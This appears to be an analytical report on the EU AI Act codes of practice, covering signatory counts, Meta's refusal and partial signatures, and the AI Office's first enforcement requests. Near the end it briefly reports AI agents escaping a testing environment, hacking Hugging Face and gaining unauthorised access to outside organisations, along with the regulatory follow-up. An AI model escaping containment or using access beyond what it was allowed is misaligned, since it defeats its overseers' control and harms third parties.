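In the last row, refusing saves 10 if the AI Office is certain to accept the company's measures. If there is a one-in-five chance that it rejects them, costing the company 60 in fines and rushed changes, refusing costs 57 on average, 2 more than signing. A company therefore has reason to refuse if it thinks the code goes well beyond the law and is confident that it can persuade the regulator to accept its measures.

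The Commission also offers lighter supervision openly, as the EPA did not in its 33/50 programme.

Companies have less reason to sign if they expect the EU to postpone the law, and it has already postponed parts of it. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. It also gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. But enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule.

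### The 2025 code and its shrinking list

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties took effect. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency** provides a standard form for documenting a model.
- **Copyright** describes how to put in place a policy that complies with EU copyright law.
- **Safety and Security** covers the management of severe risks, and matters only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

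By 1 August, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later grew to 28 companies plus xAI. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, it had shrunk to 21 plus xAI. Eight companies were no longer on it: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was new.

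The Commission's page doesn't explain the removals. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, and the code was open to companies that only planned to offer a general-purpose model. Some may have signed for the publicity and withdrawn when the AI Office was about to start checking, or the Commission may have removed firms that had no such model. Either way, the departures barely changed how much advanced AI the code covers.

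More developers are eligible to sign than are on the list, but nobody has published a count. According to TechInformed, Commission officials described a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. That is a thousandth of the threshold in New York's AI safety law, so the EU's duties apply to many more developers.

The AI Office's first enforcement requests give a rough minimum for the number of companies eligible to sign. In August 2026, the office sent copyright questions to more than 30 AI companies that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If all 22 signatories, counting xAI, were among them, at least 31 companies were eligible and at most 71 percent had signed. If none were, at least 53 were eligible and at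 most 42 percent had signed. Neither estimate counts companies that had published a summary but not signed, so uptake is probably below half.

Uptake among leading Western developers is much higher. Of the 23 companies that signed AI safety promises at the White House or in Seoul, eight have signed the whole EU code and xAI has signed part of it. Some of the other 14 may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU.

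### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the company's refusal on 18 July 2025. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, Euronews, 2025).

The last charge contradicts the code's statement, quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, that it helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones". But Meta's objection has some basis. The Act requires developers to reduce serious risks, while the code describes particular ways to do so. The AI Office has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, so a signatory that prefers another method would have to explain why it departed from the code, even if the law allows that method.

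The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker. A company that refuses to sign avoids questions about what the code's wording means, but it can't know in advance which of its own measures the AI Office will accept. The office may also ask it to compare those measures with the ones in the code, so Meta can't ignore the code completely.

MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign even after the Commission had clarified that signatories could leave out whole chapters. So either Meta objected to something in all three chapters, or it didn't want the AI Office to judge it by the code at all.

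xAI used this option. According to TechInformed, it accused the rest of the code of "overreach" and signed only the chapter on safety and security. It still has to meet the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright and show the AI Office how it does so. A partial signature is useful to outsiders because it identifies which part of a standard a company objects to, whereas a complete refusal leaves them to guess. An all-or-nothing scheme such as OSHWA's can't provide this information.

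Other companies complained and signed anyway. Kent Walker, head of global affairs at Google's parent company, warned that the Act and the code risked slowing the development of AI in Europe. His concerns were departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Microsoft said the Act needed simplifying. Meta's public criticism was harsher, but its doubts alone can't explain its refusal, because Google had similar doubts and signed.

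No Chinese developer was on the first list or the September 2026 list. The duties apply only to companies that offer a model in the EU, so a developer that sells mainly in China may not need to show the AI Office that it complies. Others may do business in Europe and have chosen to comply on their own. A general refusal to sign foreign governments' documents doesn't fully explain the absences, because Zhipu, the one Chinese company that signed in Seoul, is also missing from the list.

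### The labelling code's 266 signatures

The second code is narrower and covers the marking of AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations that use AI in their work, which the Act calls deployers, must tell people when they publish a deepfake and label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

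The Commission published the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026. Section 1 is for providers, who agree by signing to combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed information attached to the file, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Section 2 is for deployers. An organisation can sign either section or both, but it can't pick individual commitments.

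About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers'. These add up to 322, so 56 must have signed both.

The signatories include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and several Greek news sites. Two advertising brands, McCann and Universal Media, each have seven local offices on the list, so 14 of the 266 signatures may reflect only one or two decisions.

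The second code has about 12 times as many signatories as the first, but they are almost certainly a smaller share of the organisations eligible to sign. It is open to any organisation in the EU that has to label deepfakes or AI-generated text, which could include a large share of advertising agencies, publishers and broadcasters. If there were 20,000 such organisations, a deliberately low guess, the 219 that signed the deployers' section would be 1.1 percent.

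Signing requires little of many of these organisations. An agency that rarely makes deepfakes would have little to do to keep a promise to label them, and nobody checks its conduct before adding it to the list. Sellers of marking and detection tools can sign the providers' section even though the duty to mark content doesn't bind them. For them, a place on an official list may be worth having as advertising alone.

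Meta signed the providers' section, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the six appears on the deployers' list, so Meta's partial signature matches its competitors' and isn't a sign of reluctance.

### Why Meta signed the second code

The two codes differ in several ways that could explain Meta's decisions.

| | General-purpose AI code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
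| Subject | Documentation, copyright, severe risks | Marking, detecting and labelling AI-generated content |
| When Meta decided | About a year before enforcement | Days before the duties and enforcement began |
| Main enforcer | The AI Office | National authorities, with some cases for the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Signatories | 21, plus xAI in part | 266 |

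Meta's explanation for signing the transparency code suggests that it had to make few changes because, like Firm A in the invented example of two manufacturers, it already did much of what the code required. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, describes the code as consistent with Meta's work since February 2024, when the company announced how it would identify and label AI-generated content on its platforms. Meta had also recently released a demonstration tool that helps people check whether an image came from its AI.

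Google gave a similar reason. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, linked the decision to SynthID, Google's watermarking technology, and to an industry standard for recording where content comes from. This account is credible because both companies had working tools before the code existed, although companies tend to present a commitment as something they already believed in.

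The code's narrow subject probably helped too. Marking affects only a model's output. A company that signs doesn't have to accept the Commission's preferred way of handling copyright or judging whether a model is dangerous, both of which affect how a developer trains and releases a model.

The approach of enforcement can't explain by itself why Meta signed the second code and not the first. In July 2025, the Commission was a year away from being able to fine anyone under the first code's rules, whereas Meta announced its second decision five days before the labelling duties became binding, according to PPC Land. But enforcement of the first set of duties began on the same day the labelling duties took effect. The 2025 code was still open, so Meta could have signed it that week too, but it was still missing from the list of signatories in September.

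The difference in enforcers may have mattered more. National authorities handle much of the enforcement of the labelling rules, so a large platform could face questions in any of 27 countries. In *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, the European Commission promises that signatories can rely on the code whichever authority supervises them. For the duties on general-purpose models, Meta deals with a single office in Brussels, so it has less to gain from a standard that everyone recognises. This explanation is speculative, since Meta doesn't mention it. Many countries have also been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervision, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

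De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, interprets the decision more generously, saying that Meta had opposed European rules on ideological grounds but evidently came to think the scheme was intelligent. This is hard to believe given the announcement, the second half of which PPC Land describes as a warning about the regime Meta had just joined.

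Amazon and IBM made the opposite choice. They signed the 2025 code but were not on the labelling list on 18 November. Of the 21 companies that signed the 2025 code in full, 11 had also signed the labelling code. Companies seem to have considered each code separately, so a single refusal is a poor guide to a company's attitude to European regulation.

### What a refusal predicts

Other AI schemes offer some evidence on whether signatories disclose more about safety. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024, before the EU code existed. Any difference in scores between companies that later signed the code and those that didn't therefore reflects self-selection rather than an effect of signing. Hiroshima reports are a second comparison. The averages and counts below combine both sources with the EU's list of signatories.

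| | Signed the whole 2025 code | Didn't sign, or signed in part |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the White House commitments | 68% (7 companies) | 42% (9 companies) |
| Had filed a Hiroshima report by November 2026 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 15 |

Signatories had published more on average. Part of the gap exists because the non-signatories include Palantir, Scale AI and Salesforce, whose main business isn't developing advanced models. A company that doesn't offer a general-purpose model in the EU also has no reason to sign.

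Meta doesn't fit the pattern well. Amazon, IBM and Cohere all signed the EU code, yet Meta's score equalled Amazon's and was well above the other two. Meta also had a public frontier safety framework when it refused, so its refusal didn't mean it lacked a safety policy. However, neither Meta nor xAI has ever filed a Hiroshima report, so refusing the EU code does match their behaviour towards another scheme that asks for detailed answers.

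These comparisons measure how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the EU code, including the safety chapter. The incidents show that signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid serious failures. They don't prove that signatories are more dangerous, because signatories run some of the most capable agents and another company might not have disclosed a similar incident.

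### Questions for signatories too

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This is consistent with the promise that signing is optional, but it confirms that the code has become the benchmark for companies that refused it.

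Some developers of the most advanced models received further questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the office hadn't questioned every developer because it had already been in close contact with some. The office decided which developers to ask about copyright based on whether they had published their data summary and answered informal requests. Neither criterion involved signing the code, although signatories may have been more likely to meet both.

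In October, Euronews reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents' attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. Lawyers have questioned whether the office can act at all, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. If they are right, signing or refusing a code would not change what the law allows the office to examine.

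So signing has not protected companies from scrutiny after something went wrong. It may still reduce routine questions, as the Commission promised, but outsiders cannot compare how many requests signatories and non-signatories received because most recipients are not public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

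The advantage of signing also depends on how much checking the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A small team has good reason to rely on the code, since it can check signatories against one familiar list of measures but must separately assess each company that refused. If the team is too busy with incidents to make those assessments, companies that refused will face fewer questions than the Commission warned of, and signing will offer less of an advantage.

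Delay might not help such a company for long. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The procedure would cover both Google, which signed the 2025 code, and Meta, which didn't.

Meta has kept in contact with the Commission despite its refusal. Κωστάκη (2026) reports in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* that the Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had told it about the coming European release of Muse, Meta's AI agent. If the AI Office examines Muse more closely than signatories' agents, that would be the first public evidence of how refusing the code disadvantages a company.
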